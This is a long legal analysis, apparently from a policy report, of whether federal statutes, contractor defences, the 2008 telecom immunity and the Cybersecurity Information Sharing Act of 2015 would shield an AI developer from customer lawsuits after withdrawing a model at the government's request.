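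A withdrawal ordinarily meets none of these conditions. The customers are suing over the loss of a commercial service that the government didn't buy or design. Many AI developers have government contracts, but those contracts don't help against claims from unrelated customers.

A developer could try to strengthen its argument under *Boyle* by signing a federal contract that required it to suspend a model for all users whenever a named official asked. If a customer then sued, the developer could argue that state contract law was penalising it for doing what the federal contract required. The customer would have a strong counterargument, because the developer signed both contracts and could have warned her about the conflict.

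*Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940) supports a related defence. A landowner sued a contractor whose work on the Missouri River had washed away part of his land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable for carrying out work that Congress had validly authorised. To use this defence, a developer would need to show that it was doing the government's work and that the official had valid authority to assign it. A developer that acted on an informal request from an official with no power over AI models would probably be unable to show either.

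The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology, such as airport scanners. The company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and may designate it. Designation caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department required. If the product passes a further review, courts presume that the contractor defence applies.

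A developer might obtain a SAFETY Act designation for a model that detects cyberattacks, but the designation wouldn't protect the developer from claims over withdrawing the model. The Act covers claims arising from an act of terrorism in which the technology was used for defence or recovery. A withdrawal is usually meant to prevent an attack, and customers' losses come from not having the product. The application also takes months, so a company that applied after receiving an emergency request wouldn't get a designation in time.

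### The meat packers' argument

In spring 2020, federal officials urged meat plants to stay open despite the spread of Covid-19. Families of workers who died after catching the virus at Tyson's pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, sued the company in state court. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court using a law for defendants who act under a federal officer. It argued that the government had designated food production as critical infrastructure and asked the industry to keep operating.

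The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021). Officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to, and running a private business that the country needs doesn't count as assisting the government. Tyson also pointed to an executive order on meat plants that President Trump signed on 28 April 2020 under the Defense Production Act. But the workers had been exposed before then, and the order delegated powers to the agriculture secretary without commanding Tyson to do anything.

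Workers at Tyson's Texas plants brought similar cases, which the Fifth Circuit also sent back to state court in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). The same court had excused McDonnell Douglas in 1976 for yielding to informal pressure.

The two Fifth Circuit decisions are compatible. The aircraft suppliers gave up profitable work because officials who could force them to comply had threatened to do so. Tyson was urged to do something it had its own commercial reasons to do. An AI developer that withdraws its newest model loses sales, which makes it look more like the aircraft suppliers, but it would still need to show that the government did more than encourage the withdrawal.

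These rulings decided only which court should hear the cases. They did not decide whether Tyson was liable or had a federal defence, and Tyson could still raise that defence in state court. They are still a warning to any developer that plans to rely in court on a White House request to withdraw a model. Even if the developer succeeded in moving its case to federal court, the customer's claim would continue.

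### What an agency can promise without a statute

An agency can promise not to investigate, not to seek a fine, or to settle on easy terms, and courts rarely interfere with those choices. A company that relies on official guidance may also have a defence if the government later prosecutes it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court said that a company charged with polluting a river should be allowed to show that the government's own regulations had misled it about what was legal.

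Customers are in a different position because they own their claims. A contract claim usually arises under state law, and a federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. Even close federal supervision may not block a state-law claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer over its warnings. The Supreme Court upheld her award even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label and had stated that suits like hers interfered with its work.

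A letter from the Commerce Department promising a developer that it "will face no liability" for a withdrawal would therefore bind the department at most. The letter could be more useful as evidence than as a promise. If it recorded the time of the request, the danger, the official's legal authority and what would happen if the developer refused, it would help the developer show that the government had coerced it.

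### The November 2026 advice to agencies

At a meeting on 12 November 2026, officials from President Trump's Super Intelligence Force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. An unnamed administration official described the advice to Bloomberg and said that fear of regulators might be discouraging companies from sharing important information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays Bloomberg's report. Trump had set up the Force in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

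News outlets disagreed about whom the advice was meant to help. Bloomberg emphasised AI companies that report serious incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described the advice as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reported that it was for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

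Geller's version is the most convincing because he quoted the task force on organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". It also fits an administration statement, reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, that officials at the same meeting discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. Leniency for developers of models that carry out attacks would have been a sharp reversal for Clayton, who said in October of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026).

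On any of these readings, the advice is about cyber incidents and regulators, so it doesn't cover a customer's lawsuit over a withdrawn model. Suppose a developer reports a dangerous jailbreak and takes its model offline, and the FTC promises not to act for a year. That promise has some value, since only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But a law firm that had paid for a year of access could sue the next day for breach of contract or under California's consumer laws, if its contract allowed. It could also wait, because California generally gives people four years to sue over a written contract. The state's attorney general could also sue.

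Reporting an incident to the government might make a private suit against the developer easier. The report would be a dated description of what the developer knew, and a plaintiff could ask for a copy during the lawsuit. A company that reported because regulators had promised leniency could therefore end up giving evidence to plaintiffs who aren't bound by that promise.

### The checks in order

A lawyer with little time should work down this table and look closely at the first row that fits.

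| Protection | What triggers it | Whom it covers | Is an informal request enough? | Would it reach an AI withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707 | Compliance with an order under the Defense Production Act | Anyone who complies | Yes, under *Eastern*, if officials could compel compliance under the Act | Only if officials use the Act, most plausibly to take over capacity |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Compliance with an instruction or direction under the Act | Anyone who complies or relies on it in good faith | Possibly, if the official has authority under the Act | Yes, if the directive rests on this statute |
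| Export Control Reform Act | None; the Act has no shield against customers | Nobody | No | No; the developer needs a contract-law excuse |
| Contract-law excuse | A government order or real coercion | The party that could not perform | Possibly, if there is a credible threat | Yes, but customers may still get refunds |
| Government contractor defence | Following precise government specifications | Government contractors | No | Very unlikely |
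| SAFETY Act | A terrorist attack involving a designated technology | Sellers of the technology and some others in the supply chain | No | No |
| Federal-officer removal | Acting under a federal officer | Companies doing the government's work | No, if it is only encouragement | Unlikely, and it only changes the court |
| Agency promise | An agency's decision not to enforce | Companies the agency chooses | Yes, if the agency agrees | Only against that agency's own penalties |

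## Immunity granted afterwards: the telephone companies in 2008

A developer without any of these protections could still hope that Congress would grant it immunity after a withdrawal. In July 2008 Congress gave telephone companies immunity from lawsuits over a secret surveillance programme that they had allegedly joined at the government's request. By then their customers had been suing them for two and a half years.

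### What officials put in writing

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States if it suspected that someone on either end had links to al-Qaeda. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the NSA would generally have needed an order from a special court that sits in secret. The administration argued that the president's constitutional powers and Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force made an order unnecessary.

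The NSA needed help from the companies that ran the network, so officials wrote to them at regular intervals. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), the report in which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended immunity, is the main public account of these letters. Officials told the companies in every letter that the president had authorised the activity, and in all but one that the attorney general had determined it to be lawful. In the exception, which covered less than 60 days, they cited the president's counsel instead. That letter probably dates from March 2004, when the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve the programme and the White House continued it anyway. A careful company lawyer might have noticed the change and asked about it.

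The committee did not name the companies that received letters. Much of the public evidence about AT&T came from Mark Klein, a retired technician, who described equipment that copied internet traffic into a locked room in the company's San Francisco building.

### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, the main local telephone company in much of the western United States, turned the NSA down. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the agency had asked Qwest for its customers' call records, which list who called whom and when. Qwest asked the agency to take the request to the FISA court. According to the newspaper's sources, the NSA refused because the court might not agree, and also rejected Qwest's suggestion of a letter from the attorney general's office.

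Joseph Nacchio, who ran Qwest until June 2002, said through his lawyer that he refused the request because the government had no warrant or other legal process, and because he believed that handing over the records would violate telecommunications privacy law. USA Today's sources said that Qwest also worried about heavy fines. Fear of liability therefore seems to have contributed to at least one refusal, though the company's main objection was that the request looked illegal.

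This account is not fully reliable. USA Today later said it could not confirm its reporting on two other companies, although it did not withdraw its account of Qwest. Nacchio also had his own interests to protect when he claimed that the government had denied Qwest contracts because the company refused an NSA request. He was defending himself against insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

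### More than 40 lawsuits

The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme on 16 December 2005. Tash Hepting and other residential customers sued AT&T the following month, and dozens of similar suits followed. *In Re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (Walker, 2009) recounts that customers typically alleged violations of the Constitution and federal statutes, and also brought state-law claims such as breach of contract and unfair business practices. An AI developer could face the same state-law claims after withdrawing a model. By October 2007, a judicial panel had sent more than 40 of the suits to the federal court in San Francisco, where Judge Vaughn Walker handled them together.

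Federal wiretap law already barred customers from suing a telephone company for giving assistance under a court order. It also barred suits if the attorney general or certain other officials certified in writing that the law required no warrant, that the request met all statutory requirements, and that the government needed the specific assistance.

The companies could not use this protection because the government claimed that their role was a state secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. A company with a valid certification therefore could not show it to the judge, and a company that had never helped could not prove that it hadn't, so both remained defendants.

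The letters might not have met the legal test anyway. The committee reported that they stated that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful, but it did not report that they contained the three statements the wiretap law required. Congress later created a separate ground of immunity based on these letters, which it would hardly have needed if the older protection clearly covered them.

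In July 2006 Walker refused to dismiss Hepting's suit, reasoning that the government and AT&T had already disclosed too much for the programme's existence to count as a secret. He also rejected AT&T's argument that it had acted in good faith, because he thought no reasonable company could have believed the alleged domestic dragnet was legal. Hepting alleged far broader surveillance than the president had admitted, and the government later denied that any dragnet existed.

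### What the companies stood to lose

The wiretap statute lets a court award each victim $10,000 without proof of any financial loss, or $100 for each day of the violation if that comes to more. For a carrier with a hypothetical 10 million affected customers, the lower of these two sums gives:

10 million × $10,000 = $100 billion

AT&T's revenue in 2007 was about $119 billion. If customers could prove only that the carrier had disclosed stored records, the Stored Communications Act's minimum of $1,000 each would bring the total to $10 billion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put the demands in all the suits together at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

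The companies were unlikely to pay anything close to these sums. Customers would have had to prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications, which secrecy made very difficult, and judges have some discretion over whether to award the $10,000. But a general counsel could reasonably worry about even a small chance of a $100 billion judgment.

No comparable statute sets a fixed sum in damages for each customer who loses access to an AI model. Under standard terms, the hypothetical developer with a $47 billion run rate faced at most $115 million in claims. The telephone companies' fear of ruin is therefore a poor guide to an AI developer's exposure.

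### How section 802 works

The U.S. Congress, in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, created a procedure for ending the suits. Under section 802, a court must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for assisting an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that at least one of five grounds applies:

1. The FISA court ordered the assistance.
2. The company had a written certification under the wiretap law or the law on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records.
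3. The company had a government directive under one of several surveillance statutes.
4. The company received a written request to help with the president's programme.
5. The company did not provide the alleged assistance.

Congress wrote the fourth ground to apply to the pending suits. It covers only intelligence activities that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, the day the attorney general told Congress that the FISA court had taken over supervision of the programme. The activity must have been designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States. The attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or one of their deputies must have made the request and indicated in it that the president had authorised the activity and that it was "determined to be lawful". Congress didn't specify who had to make that determination, so the letter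 citing the president's counsel could qualify.

The judge then checks whether "substantial evidence" supports the certification. Liu (2008) explains in *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, that the test is whether a reasonable person could reach the attorney general's conclusion, even if the judge disagrees with it. Customers and companies may submit documents and make legal arguments, but the judge may be able to decide on the government's evidence alone. Under the fourth ground, the judge doesn't decide whether the surveillance was legal or whether the company honestly believed it was.

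Most of this can happen in secret. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge must read the certification and supporting documents privately, without the customers present. The public order can contain only the result and the legal standards, not which of the five grounds applied, so customers may never learn whether the company helped.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed two certifications in September 2008, one public and one classified. In the public one, he stated that every claim fell within at least one ground, possibly including the fifth.

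The attorney general, not the company, decides whether to start this process by filing a certification, and Congress did not tell him when he should. A company that met every condition could therefore lose its protection if a new administration took a different view. Liu noted that customers might delay suing until a less sympathetic attorney general took office. The Obama administration, however, kept Mukasey's certification and defended section 802 in court.

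### The votes and the alternatives that lost

Congress disagreed about immunity for months. The House passed a surveillance bill without it in November 2007. In the Senate, the Intelligence Committee supported immunity and the Judiciary Committee voted against it, while President Bush promised to veto any bill that left it out, according to eWeek. The full Senate approved immunity by 68 votes to 29 in February 2008, and the House rejected it again in March. In June the House passed a compromise by 293 to 129, and the Senate agreed by 69 to 28 on 9 July. The president signed it the next day.

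The Senate's February version favoured the companies even more. It required judges to uphold a certification unless the attorney general had abused his discretion, and it gave customers no way to submit evidence. Liu doubted that a judge could ever have found a basis for rejecting a certification.

Senators also voted down several proposals that would have kept some form of accountability in court.

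| Proposal in the Senate | Effect | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Specter and Whitehouse, February 2008 | The government would replace the companies as defendant | 30–68 |
| Feinstein, February 2008 | The FISA court would decide whether the companies had acted lawfully or in good faith | 41–57 |
| Dodd, July 2008 | No immunity | 32–66 |
| Specter, July 2008 | No dismissal if the judge found the surveillance unconstitutional | 37–61 |
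| Bingaman, July 2008 | The suits would wait until 90 days after inspectors general reported on the programme | 42–56 |

In July, Senator Whitehouse offered another amendment that would have required the attorney general to certify that the company had a "good faith and reasonable belief" that its conduct was legal. The Senate didn't adopt that either.

Substituting the government for the companies as the defendant would have protected the companies financially and let the customers' claims continue. Opponents objected that the companies would still have had to hand over documents and provide witnesses. The state secrets problem would also have remained. Substitution would be easier to run for an AI withdrawal, where secrecy is likely to matter less, but taxpayers would bear the cost, as they would under an indemnity.

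CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, opposed retroactive immunity and wanted Congress to limit damages instead. A limit would have removed the threat of bankruptcy while still letting judges decide whether the telephone companies had broken the law.

### The constitutional challenges

Walker upheld section 802 in June 2009 and dismissed the customers' claims against the companies. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his ruling in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), which covered 33 of the suits. In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

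| Customers' argument | Courts' answer |
|---|---|
| Congress left customers without a court for their constitutional claims | They could still sue the government, and some were doing so |
| Congress dictated the outcome of pending cases | Congress changed the law, and judges still decided whether the evidence met the new test |
| The attorney general could repeal the wiretap laws case by case | A certification applies the law that Congress passed and repeals nothing |
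| Congress gave away lawmaking power without a guiding principle | The five grounds, the context and the committee's report provide enough guidance |
| Review for substantial evidence is meaningless | Judges routinely review agencies' factual findings this way |
| The attorney general was biased because he had campaigned for immunity | He certifies facts and does not judge the case, and officials may hold policy views |
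| Secret evidence denied customers a fair hearing | Customers could submit documents and legal arguments, and courts had allowed secret evidence in other national security cases |

The argument about lawmaking power came closest to succeeding. Walker called it "a close question" because Congress had listed the facts the attorney general could certify but had not told him when to do so. He upheld the section partly because it was narrow and concerned national security, and partly because the committee's report made Congress's aim clear. The Ninth Circuit had less difficulty and thought the five grounds limited the attorney general's discretion enough. A shield for AI withdrawals that let an official decide which companies to protect would invite the same challenge.

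Neither court settled whether customers have a property right in a claim they have already filed. The Ninth Circuit assumed that they do, but held that section 802 gave them enough process. Other plaintiffs argued that Congress had taken their property by cancelling their claims, but the appeals court affirmed the dismissal of their case for lack of jurisdiction (FindLaw, *In re*, 2011). Customers of a withdrawn model could make a similar argument if Congress cancelled their contract claims afterwards. That argument would be much weaker against a shield enacted before the withdrawal, because customers would have no existing claims to lose.

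### Would the companies have stopped cooperating?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence defended immunity mainly as a way to protect future cooperation. It feared that without immunity, companies "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests" unless courts became involved. As reasons, it gave the size of the suits and the publicity around them, but it cited no company that had refused a lawful request because of them. The committee had heard from companies in private and read classified documents, so it may have had evidence it couldn't publish.

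The available records suggest that the suits changed the terms on which companies cooperated. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, after the New York Times story one company became uneasy about supplying call records voluntarily and preferred a court order. The FISA court issued the first such order in May 2006, when the suits were already under way. The company kept supplying the records to the government, but on a firmer legal basis.

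Congress strengthened that basis in August 2007 with a temporary law that let officials compel companies to assist and protected those that obeyed. Yahoo challenged the directives it received under this law, arguing that they violated its users' constitutional rights. It complied in May 2008, only after the FISA court ordered it to and the government sought fines of $250,000 a day.

The administration's best evidence came after the temporary law expired in February 2008. Mukasey and the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told Congress that some companies had delayed or refused new surveillance requests and that the government had lost intelligence as a result. Within about a day, officials announced that the companies were cooperating again, at least for the time being. The episode supports the claim that legal uncertainty can cause delay, but the uncertainty was about future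 requests under an expired law. Congress could have resolved that uncertainty without cancelling suits over past conduct.

In January 2008 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that telephone companies had cut off some FBI wiretaps simply because the bureau hadn't paid its bills.

None of this proves that the companies would have cooperated indefinitely without immunity. From 2007 they knew that the White House and many senators wanted to protect them, which may have kept them on good terms with the government. Their cooperation after 2008 doesn't settle the matter either, because the 2008 law also gave companies payment and immunity for obeying future directives, and these terms may have influenced them more than the cancellation of the suits.

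The committee also wanted companies to keep demanding proper paperwork, so it called the immunity "a one-time response to an unparalleled national experience". Companies that believed this had little reason to expect immunity the next time they acted on an informal request, but any that doubted it had less reason to insist on the paperwork.

### Who held the government to account

Opponents argued that immunity removed a check on illegal surveillance. A telephone company that risks a ruinous judgment has a strong reason to ask for a warrant, as Qwest did. Senator Russ Feingold compared immunity to a "get out of jail free" card. In the July 2008 debate, one opponent objected that judges would have to accept the executive's own conclusion that the surveillance was lawful (Congressional Record, 2008).

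Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, replied that the government should answer for its own requests: "The onus is on the administration, not the companies" (RCR Wireless, 2007). His argument is persuasive if customers can hold the administration to account. Congress did not restrict suits against the government, and both courts relied on this when they upheld section 802.

Those suits achieved little. Hepting's lawyers sued the NSA in September 2008 on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers. Walker dismissed the case in January 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in December 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The customers later lost again, in part because the evidence was secret, and the Supreme Court refused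 to hear their appeal in June 2022. In another case, Walker awarded two lawyers $20,400 each for illegal surveillance. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in August 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims against the government.

The suits against the companies were one of several checks on the programme, so critics who called them the only one overstated their case. Journalists had exposed the programme, the FISA court had taken over its supervision before Congress granted immunity, and the 2008 law also required inspectors general to review it. Secrecy might have defeated the suits against the companies too. But immunity removed the best chance of a court ruling on whether the programme was legal, and the suits against the government did not make up for that loss.

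### How withdrawing a model differs

The telephone companies' customers didn't know that anyone was listening to their calls. Customers of an AI model notice its withdrawal within minutes, and journalists start asking why. The public therefore depends less on lawsuits to discover what happened, though a developer and the government could still hide that officials had requested the withdrawal.

Surveillance laws restrict what telephone companies may disclose, and Congress set large damages to deter violations. The 2008 immunity therefore weakened rules that protect people from the government. By contrast, a developer that switches off a model usually breaks, at most, a private promise to supply a service. But if officials wanted a model withdrawn because they disliked its answers, users' free-speech rights would also be at stake, and a shield that covered any government request would help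 officials censor the model.

A company that secretly shares customers' calls loses no sales unless someone finds out, so the threat of lawsuits may be one of its few financial reasons to refuse. An AI developer, however, loses revenue as soon as it withdraws a model, so it would still have a financial reason to question a request even if a shield protected it from lawsuits.

The harm from withdrawing a model is also easier to limit, because a developer can restore the model and refund its customers, while a telephone company cannot take back a conversation that the NSA has recorded. The surveillance programme ran for more than five years, which gave companies time to take advice and question each new letter. Anthropic had 90 minutes on 12 June 2026. The case for excusing a developer's honest mistake is therefore stronger on the first day than after a month.

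AI developers would rarely need section 802's secret procedure. The telephone companies couldn't prove their defence without revealing state secrets, but a developer can usually show a judge the request it received, unless the evidence of danger is classified. If Congress had copied the fourth ground for AI withdrawals, however, the developer would have needed a written request, so the 1 pm phone call to Anthropic would not have qualified.

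## Protection granted in advance: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In December 2015 Congress took the opposite approach and promised companies protection before they acted. The 2015 Act, often called CISA 2015, lets companies share information about cyberattacks with each other and with the government, and bars lawsuits over that sharing if they follow its rules. Unlike the telephone companies, they don't need an attorney general's certification afterwards. The Act has lapsed twice since September 2025, which gives some idea of how companies behave when they lose legal protection.

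### What companies may share

The Act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that attackers use, a way of getting past a security control, or a software flaw. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks traffic from that server.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a company to share either kind with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. This permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides privacy statutes that might otherwise forbid the disclosure. A company may also monitor its own network for threats, and another organisation's network with written consent.

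Congress wrote these definitions years before people began jailbreaking chatbots. Amazon's report on Fable 5 contained a working exploit for a software vulnerability, which would probably count as an indicator. It is less clear whether the jailbreak itself would count, because the Act defines security controls as protections for an information system, and Fable 5's safeguards mainly protected other people's systems from its users. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because it doesn't threaten a computer system.

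Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that he could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share. He still wanted Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The Act currently excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, so a developer reporting a distillation attack might have to show that the attack involved more than such a violation.

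### The conditions

Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove any personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It can check by hand or use software set up to do this. The duty covers only information the company knows is personal when it shares the indicator, so the company shouldn't lose its protection because a careful reviewer missed a name. The company must also secure the information against unauthorised access and respect any lawful restrictions the sender placed on it.

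To be protected from lawsuits, a company that reports to the government must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts reports by email, web form or automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a company talking to its own regulator about a threat. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise describes the protection from lawsuits as an extra benefit of using Homeland Security's channels.

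An AI developer could easily use the wrong route, because the officials it knows best may work elsewhere in government. If it emails a vulnerability report to a contact at the Commerce Department, the Act still permits the sharing, but the developer can't count on a court to dismiss a suit over it. The rule on routes doesn't mention phone calls, so it is unclear whether Andy Jassy's call to White House officials about Fable 5 would have qualified for protection.

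### What a company gets in return

If a company meets the conditions, nobody can sue it for monitoring its network or for sharing or receiving the information. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss such cases promptly. This is immunity rather than an affirmative defence, although a company may still have to produce evidence that it met the conditions. The section does not protect a company that broke a condition, even in good faith.

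The Act also keeps shared information fairly confidential. The public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and a company doesn't give up trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it. Regulators can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities, but they can draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules. A plaintiff can still ask for the company's own records of the same events.

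The act exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other investigate and fix a threat. Two developers could therefore work together on a filter to block a prompt that makes both their models write exploits. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or sharing plans for future competition.

Companies can also decline to take part. The Act doesn't let officials demand information or make a federal contract depend on a company's sharing indicators. It doesn't require companies to act on a warning either. A developer that receives a rival's report and leaves its model online hasn't breached the Act, though people harmed by the model could still sue under ordinary law. Other statutes can require reporting, and the 2015 Act doesn't change them.

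### One report, sent two ways

Suppose a developer notices that someone is using its model to attack hospital billing software. The developer's security team writes a report with the attacker's server address, the flaw in the software and the prompts that produced the exploit. The prompts contain the names of eleven patients, copied from a stolen file. The names have nothing to do with how the attack works, so the team deletes them. It submits the report through Homeland Security's web form and sends copies to two competitors.

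The account turns out to belong to a security company, which says it was testing the software with permission and sues the developer for disclosing its prompts. The developer shows the judge the report, the record of the deletions and the receipt from the web form. The judge should dismiss the case without deciding whether the security company was telling the truth, because the report described a real software flaw either way.

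Suppose the team hurries and sends the full log, even though an engineer has pointed out the patients' names. The developer has failed to meet a condition it knew about, so one of the patients could sue. She would still need a valid claim under privacy law, and the developer would keep its ordinary defences. But it would have to fight the case instead of getting it dismissed at the start.

### Why the Act doesn't protect a withdrawal

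The next morning, an official phones the developer and asks it to take the model offline. The developer agrees, and a law firm that relied on the model sues for breach of contract. The 2015 Act doesn't protect the developer from this suit, even if it reported the attack exactly as the Act requires, because the law firm is suing over the lost service, not the report.

The developer's best argument would be that withdrawing the model was a defensive measure, because it was an action on a computer system that reduced a known threat. That roughly fits the definition. But the Act authorises a company to take such measures on its own system to "protect the rights or property of the private entity", and this withdrawal mainly protected hospitals. The argument would be stronger if attackers were using the model to break into the developer's own servers.

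Even then, the developer would not get immunity. The liability section covers monitoring, sharing and receiving, but not operating a defensive measure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities shielded from liability, but the statute's wording doesn't support that. A developer whose lawyers relied on the summary could face liability it didn't expect.

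The law firm could also rely on the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, under which nothing in the Act should be read to "amend, repeal, or supersede" a contract or terms of service between companies. If the developer had promised the law firm 99.5% uptime, that promise would remain in force whatever the court decided about defensive measures.

This clause also causes some trouble for sharing. Suppose the developer had promised the security company that its prompts would stay confidential. The liability section bars suits over sharing that follows the Act, but under the contract clause the Act doesn't override contracts. The developer would argue that the bar on suits has no exception for contract claims, and the security company would argue that making the promise unenforceable amounts to overriding it. A developer can avoid the problem if its standard terms reserve a right to share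 threat information.

The antitrust exemption is also poorly suited to withdrawals. If three developers shut down their models together, they might call it "assistance" in reducing a threat, but a customer would argue that they had agreed to stop selling a product. If they also told each other when their models would return, the customer could call that an exchange of information about future competition, which the exemption does not cover.

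| Action by an AI developer | Does the Act authorise it? | Does the Act bar suits over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring its own network for attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Sending an indicator to a competitor | Yes, without known irrelevant personal data | Yes |
| Sending an indicator to Homeland Security by web form | Yes, without known irrelevant personal data | Yes |
| Emailing an indicator to another federal department | Yes, without known irrelevant personal data | Generally no |
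| Blocking an attack on its own servers | Yes | No |
| Withdrawing a model to protect outsiders | Probably not | No |
| Agreeing with competitors on when to withdraw | No | No |

### How much companies shared

The Department of Homeland Security runs the Automated Indicator Sharing programme to carry out the Act. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server that exchanges indicators with the government's server in real time. Most indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, though companies can add their own. The Congressional Research Service also notes that inspectors general have not found personal information shared in violation of the Act, which was one of the main worries in 2015.

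Participation has been disappointing for much of the programme's life. In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the indicators they shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The volume later recovered, rising from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, according to the inspector general's September 2025 report.

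The Act's legal protections didn't change between 2020 and 2024, so they can't explain either swing. The inspector general attributed the fall to two causes. An important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about transferring its data, and the programme's managers had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A 2020 report had found that few participants shared information of their own, and that this hurt the quality of what everyone else received.

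These figures cover only one government system, so they are a poor measure of how much companies share overall. A bank may exchange indicators with other banks every day through an industry group, which the Act also protects, and never connect to Homeland Security's server. A few large contributors can also change the total substantially, and an urgent warning counts the same as an old web address in a raw count.

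In March 2016, three months after the Act became law, McAfee Labs published a survey of nearly 500 security professionals in several regions. Among those whose organisations had not adopted shared threat intelligence, 54% cited corporate policy and 24% cited industry regulations. Some also worried that others could trace the data back to their company or to them. Some of those corporate policies may stem from fear of lawsuits, but the survey doesn't distinguish that from ordinary secrecy.

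The government's own information has also been hard to use, for reasons a liability shield wouldn't fix. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described plans to make it easier to declassify indicators, simplify connections to the sharing tool, and improve the quality and timeliness of its data. The agency in charge had also made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help other agencies that struggled with the technology or its cost.

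Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes a GAO report of 20 November in which experts called uncertainty about liability a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The report's 16 policy options included long-term liability protection for sharing information. This supports the case for a shield, but the evidence is expert opinion about companies' motives rather than a record of their behavior.

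In 2022, Congress decided that voluntary sharing was not enough and required critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2015 law is meant to prevent attacks, while the 2022 law is meant to learn from them afterwards. Still, Congress chose to compel those reports rather than encourage them with immunity. The rule to implement the 2022 law missed its October 2025 deadline, and Bureaucracy Times reports that it was still under White House review in November 2026.

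### Two lapses

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. When renewal talks stalled, Congress tied the Act's expiry to short-term government funding bills.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
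| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another temporary extension |

The first lapse looked like a natural experiment, since companies that had relied on the shield for a decade suddenly lost it. The law firm Goodwin warned in *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) that the lapse could discourage sharing and weaken cooperation between companies and government. The Congressional Research Service thought companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for cybersecurity services between companies "may collapse".

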